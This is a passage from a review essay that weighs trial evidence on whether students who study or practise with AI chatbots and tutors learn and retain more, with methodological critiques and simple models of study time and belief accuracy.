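The order of the groups stayed the same, but the later differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.118). The researchers estimated that a trial this small had only a 43% chance of detecting differences of the size they saw. The students also took no test beforehand, and the questions covered material they should already have known, so some of the 6.2 may not be due to ChatGPT.

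The most dramatic result in favour of chatbots comes from Tamil Nadu, India. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention*, Padmavathi, Murugan and colleagues (2026) enrolled 149 second-year students, who studied one class of antibiotics from textbooks and, at least a month later, another class with a chatbot of their choice. Both times, the students had a 15-minute lecture followed by an hour of study. A month after the textbook session, they averaged 7.8 out of 30, up from 6.3 before studying. A month after the chatbot session, they averaged 15.5, up from 4.7. The one-month averages come from the 99 students who took both tests.

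Not all of this can be credited to the chatbot. The two sessions covered different drugs, the chatbot always came second, and students received advice on writing good prompts but none on using textbooks. By the second round they had also taken the full series of tests once, so they could expect more after a week and a month, and nothing stopped them from revising. Some may have done so, because scores were twice as spread out a month after the chatbot session as a month after the textbook session (SD 8.2 against 4.0), as would happen if only some students had revised. Padmavathi and colleagues say that the study does not establish cause.

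A crossover trial can avoid several of these problems because each student uses both methods, in random order. *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* (Roark, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossover trial with 44 second-year students at the University of South Carolina. The students prepared for one case discussion with a custom AI tutor, which asked them to explain their reasoning, and for another with their usual resources. On the exam at the end of the block, they correctly answered 84% of the questions about the case they had prepared with the tutor and 75% of those about the other case.

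The difference was just short of statistical significance (P = .052). With only two exam questions per case, it amounts to about eight answers out of 88. An earlier quiz, given two to four days after each discussion, showed no advantage for the tutor, with students averaging 1.8 out of 2 with the tutor and 1.9 with their usual resources. Sixteen of the 42 students who answered a survey about their usual preparation said they had used general AI tools for it, so the study did not compare the tutor with studying without AI.

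Daniel, Nivethitha and colleagues (2026) followed students for longer in *Integrating ChatGPT into knowledge-retrieval tutorials in undergraduate medical education*. At a medical college in South India, 253 students attended weekly two-hour sessions for four weeks. They answered hard questions from memory, discussed their reasoning with ChatGPT under a teacher's supervision, and revised their answers. Their scores rose from 12.8 out of 20 before the sessions to 15.2 immediately afterwards, and were about 3.7 points above the starting level after three months.

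Every student had attended the sessions by then, so there was no comparison group to show whether the sessions caused this apparently excellent retention. Scores rose further in the month after the sessions ended, which suggests that ordinary teaching or practice with the tests contributed. Even if the sessions caused the whole gain, much of it might come from retrieval practice, which helps without a chatbot.

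### Study time and learning per hour

A chatbot can change what a student knows about a topic by changing how long she studies it or how much she learns in each hour. Let T be her hours of study and r the average amount she learns and retains per hour, with the subscript 1 for studying with a chatbot and 0 for studying without one. What she knew beforehand cancels out, so the effect on her knowledge is:

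K₁ − K₀ = (T₁ − T₀) × r₀ + T₁ × (r₁ − r₀)

The part before the plus sign is the effect of the change in study time, and the part after it is the effect of the change in learning per hour. Suppose a student without a chatbot studies for five hours and retains ten facts per hour, or 50 in all. With a chatbot she retains twelve facts per hour but stops after three hours, so she ends up with 36. The shorter study time reduces her total by 20 facts and the faster learning raises it by six, a net loss of 14. A trial that made her study for five hours either way would find a gain of ten facts, because she would retain 60 with the chatbot, and that result would also be correct.

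Contractor and Reyes draw the same distinction and designed their trial to measure learning per hour. The table sorts the other studies by this distinction. It shows how many percentage points higher the chatbot group scored on the last unaided test, so a minus sign means that the chatbot group did worse.

| Study | Study time | Delay | Lead | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcaui | 3.2 hours with ChatGPT, 5.8 without | 45 days | −11 | Both effects together |
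| Contractor and Reyes | About 33 minutes in both groups | 1 week | +4 | Learning per hour |
| Kreijkes and colleagues (facts) | 10 to 15 minutes, slightly longer with notes | 3 days | −10 | Mostly learning per hour, compared with notes |
| Kalam and colleagues | About 9 minutes with ChatGPT or the web, 10 with course materials | 1 week | +6 over the web, +18 over course materials | Mostly learning per hour |
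| Padmavathi and colleagues | 1 hour with each method | 1 month | +26 | Learning per hour, without randomisation |
| Roark and colleagues | Free and unmeasured | End of block | +9 | Both effects together |

Study time explains some of the pattern. In Barcaui's trial, which found a large loss, chatbot users reported studying 45% fewer hours, while three of the four studies with roughly equal study time favoured the chatbot. The gain in the South Carolina trial is also consistent with this. Students there could stop when they liked, but 16 of the 26 who commented on the tutor said that preparing with it took longer than usual, so it may have increased their study time.

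But shorter study time probably explains only part of the gap. By Barcaui's own adjustment, it accounts for about two-fifths, and the rest would have to come from learning less per hour. The ChatGPT group did score more points per hour of study (1.8, against 1.2 for the others), but that ratio is a misleading measure of learning because the scores include lucky guesses and earlier knowledge. It also favors students who stop early, since later hours of study tend to teach less than the first.

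The English pupils are the clearest exception, since they learned less with the chatbot in nearly the same time. This may be partly because the trials required different work from students. Everyone in the Middlebury trial had to hand in an essay, so most of those with AI still had to choose facts and put them in order. In the English trial, pupils with only a chatbot had nothing to write except questions, while those taking notes had to decide what to write down. If this explanation is right, a chatbot harms learning less when the assignment still requires students to work with the material. The English trial gives this some support, since pupils with the same chatbot did slightly better on facts and comprehension when they also took notes.

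The delay before testing could also matter, because an early gain might fade and eventually turn into a loss. That would explain why the Middlebury and Brazilian results differ without relying on study time. The randomised trials in the table with roughly equal study time ended within a week, so they cannot rule this out. The trials also differ in the students' age and ability, the subject and the chatbot, and there are too few trials to separate these influences.

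There is better evidence that how students use a chatbot can affect their later test scores. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards working with an AI tool rather than having it do the work. The steering raised later test scores in four of them, by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. But both groups in each experiment had AI, so these results alone don't show whether the steered learners learned more than they would have without it.

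None of these trials tested students on their other subjects. Barcaui's ChatGPT users spent 2.6 fewer hours on their talks. If they used that time to study another subject, such as accounting, they may have learned as much in total as the other students.

A trial with four groups could settle much of this. Half of the students would have a chatbot and half would not, and within each half, some would study for a fixed time while others could stop when they liked. Comparing the fixed-time groups would show the effect on learning per hour, and comparing the other two would show the total effect. Software could record study time instead of relying on students' estimates, and tests after a week, 45 days and several months would show whether an early gain reverses.

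Among the randomised trials described here, Barcaui's had the longest delay before testing, at 45 days. The South Indian study followed up after three months, but by then it had no comparison group. A student who learns about photosynthesis in September and takes her exam in May has to remember it for eight months, which is longer than either study tested.

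## What happens on the exam when students practise with an ordinary chatbot?

In much of their schoolwork, students practise problems like those they will later face in an exam. A chatbot can solve the practice problems for them, but they have to sit the exam without it. Bastani and colleagues ran their trial at a large Turkish high school to find out how practising with a chatbot affects what students learn.

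In the autumn of 2023, nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic such as combinatorics and solved examples on the board. The students then practised on problems written by teachers, and finally took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to try at each.

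The groups differed only in how they practised. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, and because the school fills its ordinary classes at random, students were in effect randomly assigned too. The control group had textbooks and notes. The second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. Its prompt included the problem and instructions to tutor the student, but also to follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who asked for an answer usually got one. The third group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but with instructions never to give the full solution, to ask students for their working, and then to offer as small a hint as possible. Its prompt also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both prepared by teachers.

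The table gives scores out of 100. For the two chatbots, they are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.

| Students practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used GPT Tutor scored almost the same as the control group. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), the version of the study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports the same percentages.

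The direction of the GPT Base loss is more certain than its size. The estimated loss is 5.4 points, with a margin of error from about 1 point to nearly 10. A simpler, preregistered comparison of averages gave a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11%. For GPT Tutor, the margin runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2, so it may have slightly lowered or raised scores. Its users more than doubled their practice scores but did not clearly learn more than students with textbooks.

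Every group practised in some way, so the trial cannot show whether GPT Base users learned nothing from practice or just less than the others. Their 17% lower score does not mean that using GPT Base made them worse at maths than they were before the session.

The exam also came at the end of the same session, so it measured what students had learned from practising rather than what they would remember weeks later. It tested problem-solving more than memory for facts. The loss might have disappeared once everyone revised the topic, or grown if later lessons depended on that topic.

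### Wrong answers or copied answers

GPT-4 was poor at these problems by today's standards. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method 42% of the time and made an arithmetic error in most of the remaining cases. Students might have done badly on the exam because they had learned wrong methods from the chatbot. If so, better models would have solved the problem by now.

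Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that GPT Base lowered exam scores more on problems whose practice counterparts it had got wrong, as would be expected if its wrong methods had misled students. But their estimates are too imprecise to rule out some harm from the chatbot's errors. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a chatbot that never made mistakes would have lowered scores by about 3.5 points instead of 5.4.

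The practice scores suggest that students copied GPT Base's answers. On problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated gain in practice was 36 points, about as large as GPT Tutor's. On problems where it always used a wrong method, its users would have scored about 9 points below the control group. GPT Base's arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although students who followed the working should have caught the slips more easily.

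The chat logs are consistent with this. The most common first message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", at 31%, and many others were just the question pasted in. GPT Tutor users increasingly proposed their own answers, and by the fourth session this was their most common way to start. They also spent 13% more time with their chatbot than GPT Base users did. Some of this difference results from the design, since students had little reason to keep asking GPT Tutor for an answer it would not give.

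More surprisingly, GPT Base users did not change their habits. By the fourth session, most had already taken exams without the chatbot, and those exams counted towards their grades. About 62% of their opening messages still asked for the answer or repeated the question. They may not have realised anything was wrong, because in surveys after each exam they rated their learning and performance about as highly as the control group did.

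### The same reversal with other learners

Li, Liu and Ye found a similar reversal in a trial of 583 university students in 12 analytics courses, according to *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of their working paper *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (January 2026). Students with standard ChatGPT reportedly scored 7.14 points higher during practice than students with a search engine, but 4.18 points lower on a paper exam. The review gets the researchers' first names wrong at one point, so its figures may contain errors too.

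The comparison with a search engine adds usefully to the Turkish trial, because students without a chatbot would often search the web rather than rely on a textbook. The reported loss on questions with answer options, such as multiple choice and true-or-false, was 7.7 points. This was larger than the overall loss, so the loss on other questions must have been smaller. Perhaps students who copied a written answer took in some of the method, whereas they could copy a multiple-choice answer without reading the explanation.

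The reversal also appears among adults who were not studying for anything. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had a GPT-5 chatbot in a sidebar, with the correct solution already in its instructions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The second experiment used the same design with fractions again, and the third used it with reading comprehension.

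| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided (AI v control) | Skipped (AI v control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% v 74% | 20% v 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% v 77% | 10% v 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% v 89% | 8% v 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is unreliable. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking the chatbot. Together with a failed attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues instead excluded people based on a pretest taken before anyone had a chatbot, which removed similar shares of both groups. The gap fell from 17 points to 6 (0.20 SD),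 close to the 0.19 SD loss in the Turkish trial.

Even this gap could be due to cheating. Participants worked online, and some in the control group may have broken the rules by using their own chatbot from the start. They would still have had it for the final problems, when people who had relied on the sidebar lost access to it.

The title's claim about persistence is based on the problems participants skipped. Liu and colleagues counted a skip as a failure to solve the problem, and in each experiment extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap in scores, with extra wrong answers making up the rest. In the second experiment, which had the most participants, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Payment did not depend on correct answers, so participants lost no money by giving up. Students in a real exam have more reason to keep trying. The Turkish students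 had grades at stake, and GPT Base users still did worse, so a loss of persistence is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Homework and exam scores in a Chinese county also moved in opposite directions over a much longer period. PPC Land reports that AI cut the time students spent on assignments by about a third.

### Why scores rise in practice and fall on the exam

The copying explanation fits the evidence best. When a chatbot does work that would have taught a student something, it can raise her practice score and lower her exam score. The GPT-5 chatbot in the online experiments had the correct solutions, so a chatbot can lower exam scores without making mistakes.

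Scores differed according to how people said they used the chatbot, but this is weak evidence that the type of use caused the difference. In the second online experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People who said they had not used the chatbot solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group. Neither of these last two groups had any help from AI, so the chatbot can hardly have caused the gap between them. People who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more determined, and people who asked for answers may have been less so, although the pretest showed no clear differences between the groups.

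Comparing different versions of a chatbot is a better way to test what causes the harm. The loss in the Turkish study almost vanished with GPT Tutor, but GPT Tutor was both given correct solutions and told not to reveal them, so either change could have helped. Li, Liu and Ye reportedly used the same model for both chatbots and changed only the instructions. Students whose chatbot withheld final answers scored 9.2 points higher on the exam than those with a search engine, while those with the standard version scored lower. If the review is accurate, this is the most direct evidence that giving away answers causes the harm.

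Ordinary chatbots do not always produce a reversal. In Contractor and Reyes' trial, students who could use AI to write an essay did better on the test that followed. In Franco and colleagues' trial, participants who had studied with AI scored about as well on the exam as those who had only browsed the web. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) found both positive and negative effects on learning across three studies of coding.

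Copying could explain some of this variation. The Turkish exam problems closely matched the practice problems, so students who copied answers missed practice they needed for the exam. Writing an essay on gene editing is less direct preparation for a quiz on the subject, and a student can learn a good deal by reading what the chatbot writes. Franco and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, since their participants also had practice questions before the exam.

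The Turkish results do not support another possible explanation for the loss, that students who got most of their practice problems right became overconfident and stopped making an effort. GPT Base users were no more confident than the control group. GPT Tutor users were more confident about their exam performance but showed no clear loss. The exam also came straight after the practice, so students had no time to revise in between. Overconfidence could do more damage at home, where a student who believes she already knows a topic may not study it again before the exam.

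Students might also do worse because they have lost a tool they were used to, in which case the exam would underestimate what they had learned. But GPT Tutor users also lost their chatbot, and they scored about as well as the control group, which had lost its textbooks and notes. In the second online experiment, the control group had a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the chatbot did. This rules out the change in the screen as an explanation, but losing the sidebar was a smaller loss than losing the chatbot, because the examples only repeated solutions that everyone had already seen.

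Liu and colleagues propose a subtler version of this idea. A chatbot that finishes a task in seconds may change people's sense of how long the task should take, so working alone feels harder than before. This would explain the extra skipping, and it could happen even to someone who learned as much as the control group.

An exam several days later could help distinguish the two explanations. If students missed practice they needed, they should still be behind unless they have caught up by studying. If working alone only felt harder because the chatbot had just gone, the gap should narrow after a few days without it. The Turkish and online experiments tested people only once after each practice period, within minutes, so they cannot show whether people had a lasting loss of learning or a brief loss of patience.

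## Do chatbots built as tutors produce gains that last?

In the Turkish trial, students who practised with GPT Tutor avoided the loss that GPT Base caused, but they did not clearly learn more than students who used textbooks.

Most AI tutors, like GPT Tutor, run on the same model as an ordinary chatbot and differ mainly in their instructions. If a student asks for help factoring x² + 5x + 6, an ordinary chatbot gives her (x + 2)(x + 3), while a tutor instructed to withhold answers might ask her which two numbers multiply to 6 and add up to 5. If she is stuck, it gives a larger hint. Once she has an answer, it may ask her to explain a step or try a similar problem to check her understanding. Some tutors also have stored solutions, as GPT Tutor did. OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode from instructions of this kind, written with teachers. Students using these tutors can still open an ordinary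 chatbot in another tab.

### Gains in organised sessions

Harvard physics students learned more from an AI tutor than from a well-designed class. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave each student, in random order, one lesson with a tutor built for the course and one in an active-learning class, where students take part instead of just listening. The study involved 194 students over two weeks in 2023 and covered surface tension and fluid flow, according to an anonymous summary, *A Harvard AI tutor beat the live class* (2026). On a test straight after each lesson, students gained roughly twice as much with the tutor as in the class, according to Oreopoulos and Low (2026) in *One Click Away*.

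This comparison is more demanding than those in many trials, which set a chatbot against a textbook or a web search. But KQED reports that the researchers scheduled the at-home sessions and supervised them over Zoom, and it doubts that even Harvard students would use the tutor regularly on their own. The doubled gain straight after the lesson could also be much smaller by the end of term.

The Nigerian trial lasted longer and tested a chatbot in a much poorer school system. In June and July 2024, students in Edo State attended an after-school programme where they used a chatbot, with teachers' support, mainly to learn English. After six weeks, both groups took a pen-and-paper test on English, AI and digital skills. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* reports that students assigned to the programme by lottery scored about 0.3 SD higher than those who were not. The gain in English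 alone was 0.24 SD, so the questions about AI and computers probably account for some of the higher figure, since the other students had less reason to know about those subjects.

The World Bank describes the control group only as students who were not in the programme and mentions no substitute lessons. If they had none, the 0.3 SD gain is the combined effect of a chatbot, a teacher and six weeks of additional study. Oreopoulos and Low also put the average effect of tutoring programmes at roughly 0.3 SD, so additional study with a teacher might have produced much of the gain without a chatbot. A third group with the same after-school hours and teachers but no chatbot would have shown how much the chatbot added.

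The World Bank equates the gain with nearly two years of typical learning. That implies students typically gain only a little over 0.15 SD a year, so the comparison depends heavily on how slowly they usually progress. The World Bank also reports that each extra day of attendance was associated with higher scores, and suggests that a longer programme might do even more. But students missed sessions because of floods, strikes and after-school jobs, and those with jobs may have less time to study, which could lower their scores regardless of attendance. Better results on the end-of-year exams are more encouraging, because those exams covered far more than the programme did. The World Bank still lists the long-term effects as an open question.

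OpenAI's trial of study mode had a fairer control group. More than 300 university students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics, in sessions of about 40 minutes. Some used one of two versions of study mode, and the others used Google and YouTube with AI summaries turned off. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher. In neuroscience they scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI says technical problems cut into those students' study time, which may explain the weaker result, but it was testing its own product and so has an interest in that explanation. It called the analysis unfinished when it announced the results, and says the most important question is whether the gains last.

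### Better homework and the same exam

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, tested a tutor in an ordinary university course, where students could use it as much or as little as they liked. Their GPTutor, which is unrelated to the Turkish one, helped students write mathematical proofs. It had a chatbot that gave hints and a review tool that used instructors' solutions to highlight problem passages in students' attempted proofs. About half of the 148 students, chosen at random, got access after the first midterm exam, and the rest got it after the second.

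While only the first group had GPTutor, its homework scores were 2.7 points (0.23 SD) higher than the other group's. On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, the first group scored 2.3 points lower than the other group. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.134), and the margin of error runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 1. The third midterm is weaker evidence of the tutor's effect because both groups had used it by then.

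Chen and colleagues checked 80 of the chatbot's conversations and found that it never gave the answer, even when students pushed for it. Yet students who used the chatbot more did worse on the third midterm. Sending 100 more messages was associated with a score about 3 points lower, after adjusting for confidence and the previous exam score. Use of the proof reviewer had no such association.

One reading is that students who have to write a proof before getting help do more of the thinking. But Chen and colleagues warn that struggling students may have sent more messages, which seems at least as likely, since the chatbot did not give answers. Students could also use other resources outside exams, so some in the control group may have used ordinary chatbots. That would make GPTutor look less useful than it would be to students who otherwise had no AI.

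### Tutors that students barely use

Oreopoulos and Low ran a much longer trial, over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in maths already had short remedial sessions scheduled every day. In each school, a lottery chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website of practice exercises where pupils could open an AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, many of which also used practice software. Both groups therefore had extra maths, unlike in the Nigerian study.

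Being assigned to Khan Academy raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. The researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for a pupil who took part throughout the second year. These are respectable gains for about $15 per pupil per year, but Khanmigo, Khan Academy's chatbot tutor, may have contributed little to them. Earlier studies of Khan Academy without AI estimated about the same gain per hour of use.

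Pupils in *One Click Away* made little use of Khanmigo. Although 96% tried it at least once, the typical pupil sent it messages on only a third of the days she practised, and asked for its help in about one in six of the sessions where she made mistakes. Only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested prompts. The study therefore cannot show how much pupils would learn from an AI tutor if they used it properly.

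Younger children used a reading tutor even less. In two trials reported in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half the elementary pupils who worked without a human helper never opened the AI platform, despite having time set aside for it. Those who did open it averaged two to five minutes a week. A human helper got pupils to use it more, but usage stayed low.

One remedy is to have the tutor step in without being asked. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tried this in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* with Numi, a maths tutor that takes a pupil through the solution right after a mistake. According to FutureEd, pupils without Numi could read a worked example, which is easy to skim. Numi helped pupils with the next question, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain. The best sign of lasting learning came when the researchers built Numi into practice that pupils had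 to master before moving on, though the gain was mostly on the material they had practised.

### Lower grades at Maryland

The University of Maryland trial, mentioned earlier for its large fall in grades, tested a study assistant that the university had developed and was considering giving to all 40,000 students. According to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, the provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked the education researcher Jing Liu to test it first. Rice also co-wrote the paper on the trial, and the university deserves credit for publishing a bad result about its own tool.

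Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a trial in the autumn of 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then chose 15 of the 30 by lottery to receive an AI tutor for their classes. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew its answers from course materials the instructor had selected. It gave answers directly by default, but instructors could set it to guide students towards them instead.

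In comparisons between sections of the same course, students with the assistant had final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it, and their participation in quizzes, discussions and assignments was 0.90 SD lower. They also viewed fewer pages on the course website (0.37 SD) and visited it on fewer days (0.51 SD). Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but the evidence for this was weaker (P < 0.10, compared with the usual standard of 0.05).

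The researchers suspect that the assistant drew students away from other ways of learning. Suppose a student wants to know when her essay is due. Without the assistant, she opens the course website, finds the date and notices a practice quiz, which she takes. With the assistant, she gets the date without opening the website, so she never sees the quiz. Skipping the page does no harm in itself, but she misses some retrieval practice, and perhaps marks if the quiz counts towards her grade. The same can happen when she asks for an explanation instead of doing the reading.

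Consistent with this account, students who used the assistant were more likely than others in the same classes to say in the survey that they now asked their instructor fewer questions. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests. Only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work, which is where a tutor might be most useful.

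The trouble is that hardly anyone used it. Only about 15% of students with access opened the assistant even once, and Bartanen points out that about 40% of those had a single session. Most courses had almost no use at all. If the assistant affected only the students who opened it, and use was as low in the sections being compared, a fall of 0.37 SD across the whole class requires an average fall among users of

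0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

That would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. The same calculation for participation on the website gives a fall of 6 SD, which is absurd because a few questions to a chatbot cannot have displaced that much studying.

Bartanen concludes that a reader could reasonably dismiss the findings. He also objects to calling the assistant a tutor, because only two instructors had it in the guiding mode at the end of term. He is clearly right about that, and Liu, Sweet and colleagues say that the trial does not establish what a more guided tutor would do. The two versions of the paper describe the explanation differently. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, the October working paper, says in its abstract that the tutor "may displace" engagement with existing activities, while a version for an economics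 conference says only that it "may reduce" that engagement. The second wording is safer because it does not specify how the reduction came about.

The assistant could, in principle, have harmed students who never used it. Students may have taken an official AI tool in the course as permission to use ChatGPT for their assignments, or instructors may have prepared less help because they expected the assistant to provide it. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a critical blog post about AI in schools, reports that grades also fell among students who had not used the assistant. That would make sense if the whole class had taken the tool as permission to use ChatGPT. But if students had started giving more of their homework to ChatGPT, their homework scores should probably have risen, as practice scores did in Türkiye. Homework scores in Maryland stayed level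 or fell.

Differences between instructors would also explain why non-users got lower grades. The lottery assigned instructors rather than students, so the trial in effect compared 15 instructors with 15 others. Suppose that, because some instructors mark more strictly or teach better, their class averages have a standard deviation (SD) 0.4 times that of student grades. Two random groups of 15 would then differ by at least 0.15 student-grade SD about 30% of the time, and by at least 0.29 SD about 5% of the time, even if the assistant had no effect. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between courses but not between instructors, and it leaves fewer instructors to average over.

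Participation on the website is even more vulnerable to this problem, because students whose instructor sets a weekly quiz will have more recorded participation than students whose instructor sets none, however hard they work. Final grades are also an unreliable measure of knowledge, because each instructor awards them and may count participation towards them.

The estimated loss among first-generation students, whose parents did not complete university, was more than twice that of other students. This difference is harder to attribute to strict marking. A strict instructor would usually lower both groups' grades, so the gap should depend less on who taught which section. Still, the researchers compared several kinds of student and found few differences, so this one may be a coincidence.

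Two checks would help show whether the assistant caused the fall in grades. If the instructors who had the assistant also gave lower grades in earlier semesters, the assistant is an unlikely cause. If using the assistant lowered grades, they should have fallen most in the one or two science and technology courses where students used it heavily. If grades fell equally in courses where nobody used it, the remaining explanations would be a signal to the whole class or a difference between instructors.

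Other trials give little reason to expect such a large loss. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested a similar assistant in an introductory marketing course and found no significant difference in academic performance. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam that rewarded good scores. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD without reducing the effort students put into reading. Students with unrestricted access even did better than those who first had to read on their own, which counts against the view that a chatbot should always make students work before it helps. But students preparing for a single rewarded exam have fewer chances to disengage from the material than students in a semester-long course.

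Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that the University of Maryland is still holding off on a wider release of the tool. Waiting is reasonable even if the fall in grades was due to chance, because a tool that 85% of students ignore is unlikely to help much.

### A little maths practice in Arizona

Jing Liu also led a study of middle-school maths that had a more positive result. Schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, introduced Goblins, a practice website, to 6,000 pupils. Teachers assigned the problems, and an AI tutor helped pupils step by step through text, speech or drawings on a shared whiteboard. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a standardised test at the end of the year than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

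That figure compares users with non-users, so the difference may reflect students' motivation rather than the effect of Goblins. The organisation that commissioned the study equated the difference with three months of additional learning, which would be a large gain from as few as 50 problems spread over a year. Barshay says the study cannot prove that Goblins caused the difference, and the organisation hopes to fund a randomised trial.

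The Arizona and Maryland results do not really conflict, because the studies make different comparisons. The Arizona study compares pupils who used a tutor, by their own or their teachers' choice, with pupils who did not, while the Maryland trial compares classes that were offered a tutor with classes that were not. The Arizona study is more useful as evidence about how to get students to use a tutor. Half the pupils reached two problems a week, perhaps because teachers assigned the work or because the tutor could appear as a talking cartoon of their own teacher, but only 6% used it for at least half an hour a week.

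### What separates gains from losses

Withholding answers helps to prevent the kind of loss that GPT Base caused, but it does not guarantee a gain. Chen and colleagues' chatbot reliably withheld answers, yet exam scores did not improve. Khanmigo also withheld them, and most pupils did not use it. The larger gains came where someone organised the sessions, but most of those trials tested students soon after they had studied.

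| Trial | Comparison group | Last test | Effect of the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Active-learning class | Straight after each lesson | About twice the gain |
| Nigeria | Students outside the programme | After six weeks, plus end-of-year exams | +0.3 SD |
| Study mode | Web search and YouTube without AI | Exam after the study sessions | +15% in microeconomics, unclear in neuroscience |
| Proof tutor | Students with later access | Midterms during the course | No clear difference |
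| Khanmigo | Usual remedial maths | Each term for two years | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| Numi | Practice without AI | One week later | Small and uncertain gain |
| Maryland | Same or similar courses without the tutor | Grades at the end of the semester | −0.29 to −0.37 SD |

The five-month Python course in Taiwan offers further evidence that engagement matters. Students scored 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten final exam without devices if the system had chosen each practice problem to suit what they seemed to know. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* reports that these students spent more time on the problems and made more attempts, which accounted for almost all of the gain. The tutor's answers were presumably equally good for both groups, so the extra work is a believable explanation.

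None of the seven trials in the table tested students again months after they had stopped using the tutor. The longest gap between tutoring and a planned later test was a week, in the trial of Numi. The Khanmigo trial comes closest, because its averages include pupils who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. But the averages also include pupils who were still practising, so they do not show how much anyone retained. OpenAI and its partners are now studying nearly 20,000 students in Estonia over several months.

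A later test need not take much work. Each Harvard student learned one topic, surface tension or fluid flow, from the tutor and the other in class, with the topics assigned at random. A few questions on both topics in an exam the following spring would have shown whether students still did better on the one they had learned from the tutor.

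## Does learning from chatbots make students' beliefs more accurate?

Even a test given months later would not distinguish a student who remembers a chatbot's false date from one who never learned a date. To find out whether chatbots make beliefs more accurate, researchers must count true and false beliefs separately, for example by letting students answer "don't know" or asking how sure they are.

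### From the chatbot's error to the student's belief

The accuracy of a student's later beliefs depends on how often the chatbot is right, how often she accepts its answers, how many of those answers she retains, and what she believed before. Let c be the share of questions the chatbot answers correctly. The student accepts a share a of its correct answers and a share w of its wrong ones, and at a later test she still holds a share r of what she accepted. Out of all the questions, the shares on which the chatbot has taught her something true (T) or false (F) are:

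T = c × a × r

F = (1 − c) × w × r

On every other question she falls back on what she believed before. If she was right about a share b of the questions to begin with, then:

Later share of true beliefs = T + (1 − T − F) × b

The later share of false beliefs is F + (1 − T − F) × f, where f is the share she was wrong about to begin with.

Out of 100 questions on a topic, a hypothetical student starts with 40 true beliefs, 20 false ones and no belief about the rest. She accepts 90% of the chatbot's correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and retains half of what she accepts. The chatbot is right 98% of the time about the French Revolution, but only 60% of the time about the history of her small town.

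For the town, the chatbot gives 60 correct answers, of which she accepts 54 and retains 27. It also gives 40 wrong answers, of which she accepts 32 and retains 16. On the other 57 questions she keeps her earlier beliefs, of which about 23 are true and 11 are false.

| Out of 100 questions | Before | After (French Revolution) | After (her town) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True beliefs | 40 | 66 | 50 |
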